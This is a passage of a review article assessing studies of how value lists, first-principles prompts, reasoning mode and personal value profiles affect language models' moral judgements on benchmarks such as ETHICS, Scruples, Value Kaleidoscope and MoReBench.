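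First-principles reasoning beat plain reasoning in 43 of the 48 model-dataset pairs, and all five exceptions were on Value Kaleidoscope. It also beat the value-augmented prompt in 37 pairs, lost in ten and tied in one. On average, the first-principles prompt, which has no list of values, was 3.4 points more accurate than the value-augmented prompt.

Its largest lead over plain reasoning, 5.6 points, was on the vignettes. An earlier finding by Jin and colleagues may help explain this. When they had InstructGPT explain its verdicts, in 79% of cases it quoted the rule without mentioning the new circumstances. A model that begins by listing the facts is less likely to overlook, for example, that a customer is diabetic and urgently needs sugar. A list of general values doesn't direct attention to the facts in the same way.

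However, nobody outside the project can tell exactly what this prompt was. The template in the appendix includes a slot for "the provided Label" and an instruction to make the reasoning fit that label. If Chakraborty and colleagues had filled the slot with the correct answer, the test would be meaningless. They say they supply the correct label only when generating training material for smaller models, and that in the main tests the model must work out the label itself, but the printed template contradicts this. Their earlier preprint has the same slot, so the error, if it is one, did not arise in the final version.

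The models appear not to have seen the answers. A model given the correct label and told to argue for it should repeat it almost every time, but accuracy with this prompt ranged from 53.7% to 78.9%. The appendix most likely contains the wrong template. This template is nearly identical to the one for generating training material and, unlike the templates for the other five strategies, has no instruction to choose a label.

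Another possibility is that the best prompt in the study wasn't the one described, at least for UniMoral. The answers printed for that dataset under the heading "First-Principles Reasoning" name the most influential and least important factors in the decision. The step-by-step template asks for these, but the first-principles template doesn't. Until Chakraborty and colleagues publish the template they used in the tests, the gain of 7.3 points is hard to interpret or reproduce.

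### Examples that do not match their captions

Chakraborty and colleagues print three tables of answers to UniMoral dilemmas to show how the prompts differ. Each table covers two dilemmas and gives four answers to each, one per prompt, for 24 answers in all.

According to the captions, the first table shows cases where only the value-augmented and first-principles prompts lead to the right answer. The second shows a case where the label-only prompt alone fails. The third is supposed to show the reverse of the expected pattern, in which the two simpler prompts succeed and the more structured ones fail because the model applies abstract principles too rigidly.

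All 24 answers favour the gold label. In the first table, Alex has evidence that a corporation has harmed a local community, but publishing it could put Alex's life in danger. The gold label is to publish. The caption describes the label-only answer as a failure, but that answer also supports publishing, saying that exposing the wrongdoing fits "a sense of broader moral responsibility". In the third table, a scientist has to decide whether to publish a study that could cause panic. The gold label is again to publish, and so is the value-augmented answer, although it is presented as wrong.

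The captions may describe the original answers correctly but have the wrong text printed below them. As printed, the examples provide no evidence that values correct a model's mistakes or cause new ones. The warning in the third caption is still plausible, since it would fit the losses on ETHICS.

A second problem with the value-augmented answers is that only one of the six contains an argument based on care ethics, although the prompt was supposed to pair care ethics with Schwartz's values.

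| Dilemma | Theory in the "care ethics" part of the answer |
|---|---|
| Alex and the corporation | Care ethics |
| A politician's campaign promise | Deontology, then ethical pluralism |
| A journalist and a corruption scandal | Deontology |
| One organ for a child or a scientist | Utilitarianism |
| A study that could cause panic | Consequentialism |
| A cure that needs a distributor | Utilitarianism |

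The models may have drifted from the theory in the prompt. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An studied six models on three benchmarks and found that between 55% and 58% of consecutive reasoning steps switched from one ethical framework to another. Some answers from earlier tests may also have ended up under the wrong heading, since Chakraborty and colleagues had tested Schwartz's values with deontology, utilitarianism and ethical pluralism while searching for the best pair.

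If the examples come from other runs, the mistake affects only the illustrations. But if the models often ignored care ethics, the 3.7-point gain came from a mixture of theories that the models chose, and the prompts compared in the search for the best pair produced more similar reasoning than their wording suggests.

### Large models and small ones

Chakraborty and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which models benefit most from principled prompts. In the introduction, they write that small and medium-sized models "benefit disproportionately", and they repeat this in the conclusion and the appendix. In the regression section, they write that larger models benefit more than small ones such as LLaMA-3.2. One of their two examples of a larger model is Phi-4, which they class as medium-sized elsewhere.

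Their accuracies support neither claim.

| Gain over label only (points) | Plain reasoning | Schwartz and care ethics | First principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) | 2.8 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| Four medium models (12 to 15 billion) | 3.9 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Three large models (32 to 123 billion) | 3.6 | 3.8 | 6.6 |

The value-augmented prompt produced almost the same gains in all three groups. First-principles reasoning helped the small models slightly more, but the 0.8-point difference is small given that each group has three to five models, which vary a good deal. Compared with plain reasoning, adding the values raised scores by 1.0 points for the small models and 0.2 for the large ones, and lowered them by 0.4 for the medium ones.

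Prompt quality and model size mattered about equally on these tests, although the introduction also contains the claim that prompt quality matters more. Small models averaged 67.5% with first-principles reasoning, just above the 66.9% that large models averaged with the label-only prompt. With first-principles reasoning, large models averaged 73.5%, six points more than the small models.

### Training a small model on the reasoning

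Chakraborty and colleagues also tried to train a small model, LLaMA-3.2, to reason in the same way without the long prompt, using a technique called distillation. Two teacher models, LLaMA-3.3 and Mistral Large, generated reasoning for training examples. LLaMA-3.2 learned to reproduce the teacher's text word by word, with an additional penalty when the meaning of its reasoning differed from the teacher's. The training data consisted of 40,000 examples from Value Kaleidoscope, 18,164 from ETHICS and 882 from UniMoral. The researchers left out the vignettes because they have no training set.

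The student model's accuracy rose on all three datasets with either teacher, and it rose most when the teacher had used first-principles reasoning. On Value Kaleidoscope, the student got better at identifying when a value opposes an action, which it had often failed to do with the label-only prompt.

It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the reasoning, because the training examples also contained the correct labels, and a model trained on 40,000 labelled examples usually improves on similar ones. Training a second copy of the student on the labels alone would separate the two effects, but Chakraborty and colleagues report no such comparison.

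The teachers also received the correct label before writing, with instructions to make the reasoning support it. After training, the student gave the correct label more often, but it also presented every value as supporting its answer, probably because it had learned from such reasoning. In the trolley case, it considers seven of Schwartz's values, including achievement and power, and concludes that all of them support pulling the lever. In a case about putting an injured deer out of its misery, where the gold label is "Oppose", it concludes that all six values it considers count against doing so. These include hedonism, which the prompt defines as putting pleasure first. Before training, the same model had used hedonism to argue that ending the deer's pain was right.

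## Results from larger models and from models that reason by default

Adding a list of values to plain reasoning gave almost no benefit to the open models that Chakraborty and colleagues tested. A stronger model might make better use of the list, or might not need it. The main evidence comes from *ProMoral-Bench*, in which Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. With a value-augmented prompt, all four became less accurate on short, clear-cut cases and more accurate on long, disputed ones, though the second result is less certain and may have little to do with values.

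### Ten prompts on four models

Each model received ten prompts with fixed wording and answered each case once, at temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness. The cases came from ETHICS and Scruples. Thomas and colleagues used short commonsense cases from ETHICS, such as someone burning electronics that contain toxic parts. Chakraborty and colleagues had used the part of ETHICS about duties, so the two studies' scores are not comparable.

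| Accuracy (%) | ETHICS: zero-shot | ETHICS: chain-of-thought | ETHICS: value-augmented | Scruples: zero-shot | Scruples: chain-of-thought | Scruples: value-augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 89.3 | 50.3 | 46.7 | 55.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.7 | 91.6 | 88.7 | 54.6 | 60.0 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.6 | 92.2 | 88.3 | 34.8 | 31.7 | 37.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 49.3 | 48.8 | 57.1 |
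| Mean | 92.2 | 91.5 | 88.3 | 47.3 | 46.8 | 52.7 |
| Mean tokens per case | 179 | 228 | 1,354 | 657 | 710 | 1,968 |

On ETHICS, the value-augmented prompt scored 3.8 points below the zero-shot prompt and used more than seven times as many tokens. It ranked last of the ten prompts for GPT-4.1 and eighth for the other models.

It scored 5.4 points above the zero-shot prompt on Scruples but used three times as many tokens. It ranked third for GPT-4.1 and Claude, fifth for DeepSeek and seventh for Gemini. Its average lead over the zero-shot prompt was only 2.9 points when measured by weighted F1.

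The difference between the datasets makes sense. ETHICS leaves out cases on which people disagree, so it probably has few conflicts of values for a model to identify. Scruples contains many disputes like Joan's, where naming both her brother's need and her promise to Pete might keep a model from basing its judgement on only one of them.

The gain on Scruples is uncertain because the sample for the value-augmented prompt was small. The prompt was expensive to run, so Thomas and colleagues tried it on 300 anecdotes (150 for Claude), while they tried the zero-shot prompt on 1,466 (850 for Claude). The difference between the two prompts' scores has a standard error of about 3 points for most of the models and 4 for Claude. DeepSeek's gain of 7.8 points is the only one more than twice its standard error. On ETHICS, the losses of GPT-4.1 and Gemini are also more than twice their standard errors.

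Most of Thomas and colleagues' significance tests compare short prompts with two long, multi-stage ones, and none directly compares the value-augmented prompt with the zero-shot prompt. The closest comparison is a combined accuracy score for all the moral-judgement tasks. Its 95% intervals barely overlap, at 0.57 to 0.77 for the value-augmented prompt and 0.76 to 0.87 for the zero-shot prompt. But the score favours the zero-shot prompt, because it rescales each dataset's results so that a point on ETHICS counts about twice as much as a point on Scruples.

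### One value for every case

The value-augmented prompt adapts the template that Chakraborty and colleagues wrote for Value Kaleidoscope, where each case comes with a value to consider. ETHICS and Scruples provide no such value, and the adapted prompt names "Conformity" every time, then lists Schwartz's ten values without defining them. For Joan's story, the prompt would direct the model first to conformity, which favours keeping the promise to Pete, and then to the rest of the list.

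When Thomas and colleagues replaced the single word "Conformity" with "Self-Direction" but kept the same list of ten values, Claude's accuracy on Scruples fell from 60.7% to 54.1%, slightly below its zero-shot score of 54.6%. The fall corresponds to about ten anecdotes out of 150, so it may be partly noise.

### Small edits to clear cases

Thomas and colleagues also built ETHICS-Contrast, a set of 200 pairs of cases that differ in one detail. In half the pairs, that detail reverses the right answer, for example whether someone puts sugar or shampoo in a woman's coffee. In the other half, it makes no moral difference. Three of the researchers labelled every pair, and all three agreed on 193.

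| Accuracy on original → edited cases (%) | Zero-shot | Chain-of-thought | Value-augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0 → 94.5 | 97.0 → 95.0 | 96.0 → 89.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.5 → 91.0 | 97.5 → 92.0 | 97.3 → 89.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0 → 92.5 | 96.0 → 91.0 | 91.3 → 89.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.0 → 91.5 | 96.0 → 91.5 | 92.7 → 84.0 |

On the edited cases, all four models did worst with the value-augmented prompt. Thomas and colleagues describe Gemini as most stable with this prompt because its accuracy fell by only 2.0 points from the original cases to the edited ones. But the drop was smaller because Gemini started with lower accuracy, and it was more accurate on both versions with the zero-shot prompt. The value-augmented scores are imprecise because that prompt was run on only 150 pairs, or 75 for Claude.

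### Longer reasoning without a list

The chain-of-thought prompt is a poor control here because it produced hardly any reasoning. On ETHICS, GPT-4.1 used only 22 more tokens per case than with the zero-shot prompt, and the added instruction probably accounts for about half of them. The prompt then immediately asked for a confidence score and a label, which may have encouraged the model to skip reasoning.

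Two other prompts produced much longer answers and are more useful for comparison. In plan-and-solve, the model plans how to judge the case, carries out the plan and then gives a verdict. The first-principles prompt is similar to the one that did best with the twelve open models, but it also requires the model to relate the facts of the case to "Conformity". It therefore contains one value but no list. The table also includes a role prompt, which has the model answer as a reasonable adult or an ethics professor, and two prompts with solved examples.

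| Mean of four models | ETHICS accuracy (%) | Scruples accuracy (%) | Tokens per Scruples case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-augmented | 88.3 | 52.7 | 1,968 |
| Plan-and-solve | 92.3 | 52.4 | 1,538 |
| First principles | 90.3 | 54.6 | 1,531 |
| Role prompt | 91.8 | 55.7 | 860 |
| Solved examples | 93.1 | 54.2 | 955 |
| Solved examples with reasoning | 92.7 | 58.9 | 937 |

Plan-and-solve did as well as the value-augmented prompt on Scruples and four points better on ETHICS. The gain on Scruples may therefore come from analysing a complicated story at length, whether or not the analysis is about values. These results are averages, and the models differed: GPT-4.1 did better with the value-augmented prompt and Gemini with plan-and-solve. The role prompt did better than both on Scruples with about half the tokens, but it had an advantage because the researchers tried about ten ways for the model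 to acknowledge its role and kept the one that scored best on a separate set of cases.

The prompts with solved examples had a bigger advantage. Their examples came from the same dataset as the test cases but didn't include any of them. An example from Scruples shows both the answer format and how the forum uses its five verdicts. In one, a parent refuses to move the children's Friday film night for a partner who is exhausted from illness, and the verdict is that nobody is at fault. Many readers would blame the parent. From this example, a model can learn that the forum sometimes excuses both sides, which it couldn't learn from a definition of benevolence.

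The results fit this explanation. Examples without reasoning raised average accuracy over the zero-shot prompt by 0.9 points on ETHICS, which has only two possible answers and little disagreement, and by 6.9 points on Scruples. Gemini improved most, from 34.8% to 60.0% with examples that included reasoning. When Thomas and colleagues gave Claude only examples in which either the author or the other party was at fault, its accuracy fell by 2.7 points, so part of the benefit seems to come from including examples of the rarer verdicts.

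The examples might help much less with another community's judgements. To compare them fairly with a list of values, a researcher could take the examples from a different dataset, or add the same examples to both prompts.

### What reasoning mode changes

Many recent models have a reasoning mode that lets them work through a case at length before answering, even if the prompt doesn't ask them to. When they do, the instruction to reason adds little, so any further benefit of a value-augmented prompt has to come from the list of values and the questions about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons by default, had the smallest gain from the value-augmented prompt on Scruples. This result is consistent with that explanation, but it comes from only one model, which did poorly on Scruples with most prompts.

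In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) measured how much reasoning mode changes moral verdicts. Five models judged 100 scenarios, including trolley problems, harmless taboos and policy questions such as predictive policing. Each model answered every scenario three times with reasoning mode on and three times with it off or at its lowest setting. The models also named the ethical theory behind each verdict, choosing from five theories and "other". Madur compared the majority answers in the two modes. Brackets give 95% intervals.

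| Model | Reasoning tokens per answer | Verdict changed | Named theory changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% (0–3) | 9% (4–15) |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% (2–11) | 11% (5–18) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% (0–3) | 10% (4–16) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% (3–14) | 19% (12–27) |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 2,639 | 9% (4–15) | 15% (8–22) |

Turning on reasoning mode rarely changed a verdict, but the models differed widely in how much they reasoned. Claude's 33 tokens of reasoning amount to a sentence or two, so its result is little evidence of what longer reasoning would do. Qwen wrote 80 times as much. Gemini's "off" setting still allowed a little reasoning, which makes its two modes more alike.

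Some of the changes are probably noise. Even within a single mode, a model's three verdicts disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, and the theory it named varied on 4 to 22. Majority voting reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. Comparing two batches of answers from the same mode would show how many changes to expect by chance.

The named theory changed more often than the verdict in all five models. Madur concludes that reasoning relabels the rationale more often than it changes the decision. This is plausible, but the theory could also have changed more often because there were six labels to choose from and only two verdicts. The answer format put the verdict before the theory, so the theory may describe a decision the model had already made. The values a model names could likewise describe a decision it has already made.

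Madur had no human verdicts for these scenarios, so the study can't show whether reasoning made the models more accurate. It does indicate how large an effect could be. When there are two possible verdicts, each change either corrects an error or creates one:

change in accuracy = share of verdicts corrected − share of verdicts spoiled

If reasoning changes 9% of a model's verdicts, correcting 6% and introducing errors in 3%, accuracy rises by three percentage points. Accuracy can't rise by more than the share of verdicts that change, so a model that changes 1% of its verdicts can gain at most one point. A list of values might change more verdicts than reasoning mode does, but no study here measures the list's effect with reasoning mode on and off.

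Reasoning may matter more in disputed cases. The five models did not all agree on 21 scenarios when reasoning mode was off. On average, 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed on these scenarios with reasoning mode off, and 6.7 with it on. Agreement rose in ten of the scenarios and fell in four. Some increase was likely anyway, because Madur had selected the scenarios for their disagreement, and extreme results tend to be less extreme on a second measurement. For the same reason, some of the other 79 scenarios were likely to lose their perfect agreement, and four did. Agreement over all 100 scenarios hardly changed.

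Longer reasoning can also change a model's decisions. *Principled Under Pressure* includes a small check on 16 scenarios in which OLMo 3 could reason for up to 2,048 tokens instead of 512. Its decision changed in four of them, not always in the same direction.

Reasoning also favours some values over others. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), chain-of-thought prompting shifted the values that models expressed on Schwartz's ten dimensions, most of all towards hedonism and achievement. The shifts were small, and the four models shown in detail are old (the newest is a small Qwen3 model from 2025). But a chain-of-thought prompt may change which values a model emphasises without mentioning any, so even comparing a value list with plain reasoning doesn't perfectly isolate the list's effect.

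### Finding considerations and reaching a verdict

A model that reasons by default may still overlook relevant considerations. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether models find more considerations when asked to list them. They used *MoReBench*, for which 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 scenarios. Each scenario has at least 20 criteria, weighted from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for a critically important point.

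A language model, GPT-oss-120b, checks an answer against each criterion. The answer earns a positive criterion's weight by meeting it and a negative one's by avoiding the fault:

score = weight earned ÷ sum of all weights, ignoring their signs

Suppose answers about Joan's story are scored on three criteria: recognising the promise to Pete (+3), considering whether Joan could have told Pete the truth (+2), and encouraging people to lie whenever it suits them (−3). An answer that meets only the first earns 3 points for recognising the promise and 3 for not encouraging lying, which is 6 of 8, or 75%.

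Zhu and Lazar asked models to write at least 20 weighted criteria for judging an analysis of a scenario, as the philosophers had done. They measured how much of the philosophers' criteria the models' lists covered in 100 scenarios, and compared that coverage with the scores of the models' open-ended answers.

| Model | Coverage by the model's list (%) | Score of its open-ended answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
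| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 (3 billion) | 81.2 | 54.4 |

All seven models did better when they wrote a list of considerations, and the small models improved most. This supports the first step of a value-augmented prompt, in which the model describes what is at stake before judging. The support is indirect because Zhu and Lazar asked for considerations specific to each scenario and supplied no list of values.

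The gap between the columns probably overstates the benefit, because the judge required an open-ended answer to meet the criterion but required a list only to contain the same underlying point. One criterion, for a student who wants to take a German shepherd to college, required an honest assessment of whether a small dormitory room is suitable and humane for a large, active dog. GPT-5.4's answer failed this criterion but passed a model-written one about whether dormitory or campus life would suit the dog.

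Zhu and Lazar's follow-up shows how much such wording matters. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite the criteria it classified as too narrow, and a second model reviewed the changes. This altered 44% of the criteria and raised the average score of open-ended answers from 13 models from 70.9% to 89.3%, about as high as the best lists had scored on the original criteria. Lists earned the weight of a negative criterion only if they mentioned the fault, which put them at a disadvantage, but negative criteria carry only about a tenth of the total weight.

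It is also suspicious that Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered more of the criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro. General points such as "considers the effects on other people" may match criteria for almost any dilemma. Checking each list against the criteria for an unrelated scenario would show how much of the coverage comes from such general points.

Across 100 scenarios, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 points in 11 models' lists that were missing from the philosophers' criteria, or about five per list, and 2,542 points in the criteria that were missing from the lists. They treat the models' additional points as evidence of ability. But an extra point can be as unhelpful for predicting a verdict as a spurious value if the people judging the case would give it no weight. A model that counts all its points equally could also let minor ones outweigh the third of the philosophers' criteria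 that are marked critically important.

A response with good coverage can still reach an inaccurate verdict, and the scenarios in *MoReBench* have no gold verdicts. Its scoring is designed to allow opposite conclusions. In 30 scenarios, the experts' best arguments for opposite actions scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Finding the considerations is also harder when a story doesn't make them obvious. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) had six models list the morally relevant features of a scenario and divide 100 points among them by importance. Almost 600 people compared the answers with each other and with answers from members of the public. On 12 published scenarios, they judged four of the models significantly better than the public at finding the relevant features.

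Kilov and colleagues then wrote 12 new scenarios with less morally loaded language and more irrelevant detail. A second group of judges rated three models significantly worse than the public at the same task, and none significantly better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with an estimated 41% chance of beating the public's answer in a comparison. The researchers had picked the best of several public answers for each scenario, so typical members of the public might do less well.

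Even so, the judges found no significant difference between the models and the public in how well they combined their reasons into a clear conclusion. In the judges' view, the group that was worse at identifying what mattered did not reach noticeably weaker conclusions. If the same is true of accuracy, a prompt that improves the list of considerations may do little to improve the verdict.

### The age of the models

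Thomas and colleagues tested a value-augmented prompt on four models, all from 2025, and finished collecting answers in January 2026. Kilov and colleagues tested older models. The studies by Madur and by Zhu and Lazar include models from the first half of 2026, but neither tests a list of values. No published study appears to have tested a value-augmented prompt on any model released since mid-2026.

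A list of values may help newer models less if they overlook fewer considerations on their own. It may also help them more if they are better at ignoring listed values that don't apply. Three of the four models already scored above 92% on the commonsense cases in ETHICS with the zero-shot prompt, which leaves little room for improvement, so disputed anecdotes would be a more informative test.

*Notes on MoReBench*, a reader's commentary, notes that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra do more of their reasoning out of sight, so scores for their written reasoning will reveal less about how they reached their answers. Researchers could still run the same cases with and without the list of values and compare the verdicts with gold labels, since this doesn't require seeing the reasoning.

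## Predicting one person's judgement from that person's values

Psychologists have written about Schwartz's list of values for more than thirty years, so most models have probably learned it already and repeating it in a prompt adds little. A description of what one particular person values gives the model information it would not otherwise have.

This matters whenever people disagree. Anna thinks Joan's lie was acceptable and Ben doesn't. A prompt that contains only the story and the ten values is identical for both of them, so a single answer has to be wrong about one of them, however well the model reasons. A short description of each person makes it possible to predict both verdicts correctly:

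> Anna feels most responsible for her close family. She finds rules useful but bends them when someone she loves is unhappy.

> Ben believes that people should be able to rely on each other's word. He tries not to favour relatives over neighbours.

Researchers call a text like this a value profile. A model should predict "acceptable" when the prompt contains Anna's profile and "not acceptable" when it contains Ben's. Neither profile mentions Joan or lying, so the model still has to work out how the values apply. Chakraborty and colleagues' UniMoral prompts mix the two kinds of information by adding a general list to the self-descriptions that Kumar and Jurgens collected from annotators.

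Two earlier projects trained models to follow particular values. In *Enabling Classifiers to Make Judgements Explicitly Aligned with Human Values*, Bang, Yu and colleagues (2022) built classifiers that read a written statement of values together with the text to be judged, so changing the statement could change the verdict on whether a remark was sexist. In *From Values to Opinions*, Dongjun Kang, Park and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a language model to argue and answer questions like someone with given scores on Schwartz's values. They called this value injection, and the resulting models predicted people's opinions and behaviour better than their baselines. But value injection requires more training for each new set of scores, whereas a researcher can swap Anna's profile for Ben's by editing the prompt.

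### Writing a profile from past judgements

Few people have a value profile ready to hand over. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had a language model write one from judgements a person had already made. They used six datasets, on subjects such as political opinions and offensive comments, and followed the same steps for each person:

1. They divided the person's ratings at random into two parts.
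2. A language model read the first part and listed values or beliefs that the person might hold. The prompt asked for general beliefs that could apply in other situations, and allowed speculation.
3. A second model read this profile and a new item, and gave a probability for each possible rating.
4. The researchers compared these probabilities with the person's actual ratings in the second part.

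The second model was Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Sorensen and colleagues trained it on data from half of the people and tested it on the other half. They also trained three versions without the profile. One received the person's demographic details, one received the ratings from the first part, and one received no information about the person.

To compare these versions, they calculated how surprised each one was by the actual ratings. The loss for one rating is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the person's real answer. It is zero if the model was certain and right, and it grows quickly as p approaches zero. The usable information in a profile is the amount by which it lowers the average loss:

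usable information = average loss with no information − average loss with the profile

Suppose a model with no information about Anna and Ben gives each possible verdict on Joan a probability of 50%. The invented figures below show what a profile might add.

| The model receives | Probability of Anna's real verdict | Probability of Ben's real verdict | Average loss | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
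| Nothing about the person | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0 |
| A value profile | 80% | 60% | 0.367 | 0.326 |
| Past judgements | 90% | 60% | 0.308 | 0.385 |

The profile retains 85% (0.326 ÷ 0.385) of the usable information in the past judgements. The model predicts both verdicts correctly in the last two rows, so accuracy would not show the difference. Usable information can be negative if a misleading profile makes the model more confident in wrong answers.

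On the political opinions, the actual losses were 0.987 with no information, 0.870 with a profile written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 0.829 with up to 32 past ratings. The profile reduced the loss by 0.117 and the ratings reduced it by 0.158, so the profile retained 74% of the ratings' benefit. The table shows the four larger datasets, as the other two were too small for firm conclusions.

| Accuracy (%) | No information | Demographics | Value profile | Past ratings | Information retained by the profile |
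|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinions | 52.0 | 61.0 | 60.3 | 62.3 | 74% |
| Hate speech | 70.5 | 70.7 | 74.8 | 76.3 | 76% |
| Toxic conversations | 71.8 | 71.6 | 75.7 | 77.0 | 71% |
| Value Kaleidoscope | 59.2 | none available | 77.3 | 77.9 | 94% |

Profiles contained more usable information than demographics in every dataset that had both, except the one on political opinions, where knowing someone's ideology already helps a great deal. For hate speech and toxicity, demographics added almost nothing, and profiles raised accuracy by about four points.

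In the result that looks most relevant to moral judgement, on Value Kaleidoscope, Sorensen and colleagues used each value, right or duty in the dataset as a "rater" instead of using people. A profile is a model's guess at a hidden entry, such as honesty, based on a few actions that honesty supports or opposes. Guessing one value is much easier than describing Ben, who has many values that sometimes conflict. The study's evidence about real people covers opinions, offensive language and preferences between chatbot replies, but not verdicts on stories like Joan's.

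The 71% for toxic conversations may also be too high. Sorensen and colleagues say they wrote each profile from the same ratings that the predictor saw in the last comparison. But according to their appendix, the profile writer read all the ratings in the first part, while the predictor saw at most 16 of them. People in this dataset rated about 400 conversations each, so the first part contained about 200 ratings on average. A predictor that could use all of them might do better, in which case the profile would retain a smaller share.

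In the three datasets with real people, a profile was about as useful as four to eight of the person's past ratings placed directly in the prompt. If a researcher has more of Ben's judgements than that, showing them to the model will probably work better than summarising them in a profile. A profile has the advantage that Ben can read and correct it.

The quality of the model that writes the profile also matters. When Gemma 2 models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters wrote the profiles for toxic conversations, predictions were worse than with no information. Sorensen and colleagues also found that models without the predictor's training predicted less well from the same profiles. The share of information retained therefore doesn't show how well a profile works in an ordinary prompt.

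The predictor did at least use the profiles sensibly. For "choosing not to get a vaccine", it gave "immoral" a probability of 94% when the profile prioritised the collective good, and "moral" a probability of 92% when the profile emphasised individual liberty. Gemini matched predictions to the profiles that produced them with 80% to 96% accuracy, depending on the dataset, where guessing would score 50%. This test was fairly easy because the researchers had chosen the pairs of profiles whose predictions differed most.

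### When a profile only restates the judgements

A profile can predict a person's judgements well without identifying their values. Suppose Ben has condemned ten lies, and a model summarises this as "disapproves of dishonesty". The summary will help predict his verdict on Joan, but it only restates his record in general terms. We can't tell from it whether he cares about trust, rules or fairness to Pete, so it may be useless for a case that doesn't involve dishonesty.

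Some of the profiles for toxic conversations look like summaries of this kind, with phrases such as "high tolerance for offensive language" and "narrow definition of toxicity" that describe how strictly the person rated. Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into groups that each shared one profile. Two shared profiles, roughly a lenient one and a strict one, retained 60% of the information, and eight retained 93%. A separate profile for each person retained 71%, so much of what the individual profiles added was apparently noise.

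A stricter test would be to write Ben's profile from one kind of judgement, such as political opinions, and use it to predict another, such as judgements of stories about promises. If the profile described his values, it should still help. Sorensen and colleagues always tested a profile on new items from the same dataset, and a profile that only restated a person's habits could predict those items just as well. They acknowledge that several values could explain the same ratings, and that the model may choose among them arbitrarily.

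### Selecting the values that bear on a case

Asking people about their values in a questionnaire, instead of guessing them from verdicts, avoids this problem. But many of a person's scores are irrelevant to any one case. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested whether a model does better with only the relevant scores. They used questionnaire scores from 152 Americans on Schwartz's 19 refined values, and had models write advice for people facing a conflict of values.

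Their method gives each value a priority:

priority = the person's score × the value's relevance to the case

Scores are relative to the person's own average, so they can be negative, and a language model rates relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. The prompt then names the two values with the highest priority. It also names up to two relevant values that the person cares less about, so that the model can play them down. With some invented scores for Ben, the calculation for Joan's story would be:

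| Value | Ben's score | Relevance | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Dependability | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Conformity to rules | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Caring | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

The prompt would name dependability and conformity to rules. It would omit achievement, Ben's highest value, because the story has nothing to do with it. A wrong relevance rating could easily spoil this selection. If the model rated the relevance of achievement as 0.5, achievement would have a priority of 0.6 and would replace conformity to rules in the prompt.

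Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured how closely the order of values expressed in the advice matched the order in the person's scores. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the average rank correlation was 0.13 both with no personal information and with demographics, 0.29 with the full set of scores, and 0.37 with the selected values. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed the same pattern. The scenarios suited the method because the researchers built each one around two conflicting values.

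The study is about advice, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh say they are not trying to predict people's choices. A language model also did the measuring. When people rated how strongly the advice reflected the intended values, the version with selected values scored 4.62 on a six-point scale, only slightly above the 4.44 for ordinary advice. Still, the results suggest that a researcher who knows Ben's scores should put the few relevant ones in the prompt, rather than all nineteen.

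### Naming a single value

The shortest profile names one value. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) call this a value anchor in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*. They gave six models a 57-item questionnaire about Schwartz's refined values and told them to answer as a person with one priority, such as "obeying all rules and laws". Other versions of the prompt gave the person a name, demographic details or a short invented biography, and a basic version described nobody.

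The researchers tested whether the values in each set of answers were related to each other as they are in people. They ran each prompt 300 times per model and mapped the answers, placing values close together if their scores tended to rise and fall together. They compared the result with a map based on data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, in which the values roughly form Schwartz's circle.

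The mismatch between the two maps, where 0 would be a perfect match, ranged from 0.42 to 0.92 with the basic prompt and from 0.10 to 0.23 with value anchors. Each model ran at two temperatures, which makes twelve comparisons. Value anchors had the lowest mismatch in ten, tied with the invented biographies in one, and did worse than demographic details in the other.

The anchors work because a model adjusts the other values too. It scores the named value highest, its neighbours on the circle fairly high, and the values opposite it low. If it were told only that Ben cares about obeying rules, it would also score him fairly high on security and tradition, and low on novelty.

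This is a reasonable guess about an average rule-follower, but it may be wrong about Ben. The circle describes tendencies across thousands of people, and many individuals depart from it. Someone might, for example, care deeply about both rules and adventure. An anchor therefore makes a simulated population more realistic without making the prediction for any one member more accurate. Rozen and colleagues did not compare any of their simulated answers with a particular person's answers.

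### Simulating a country's answers

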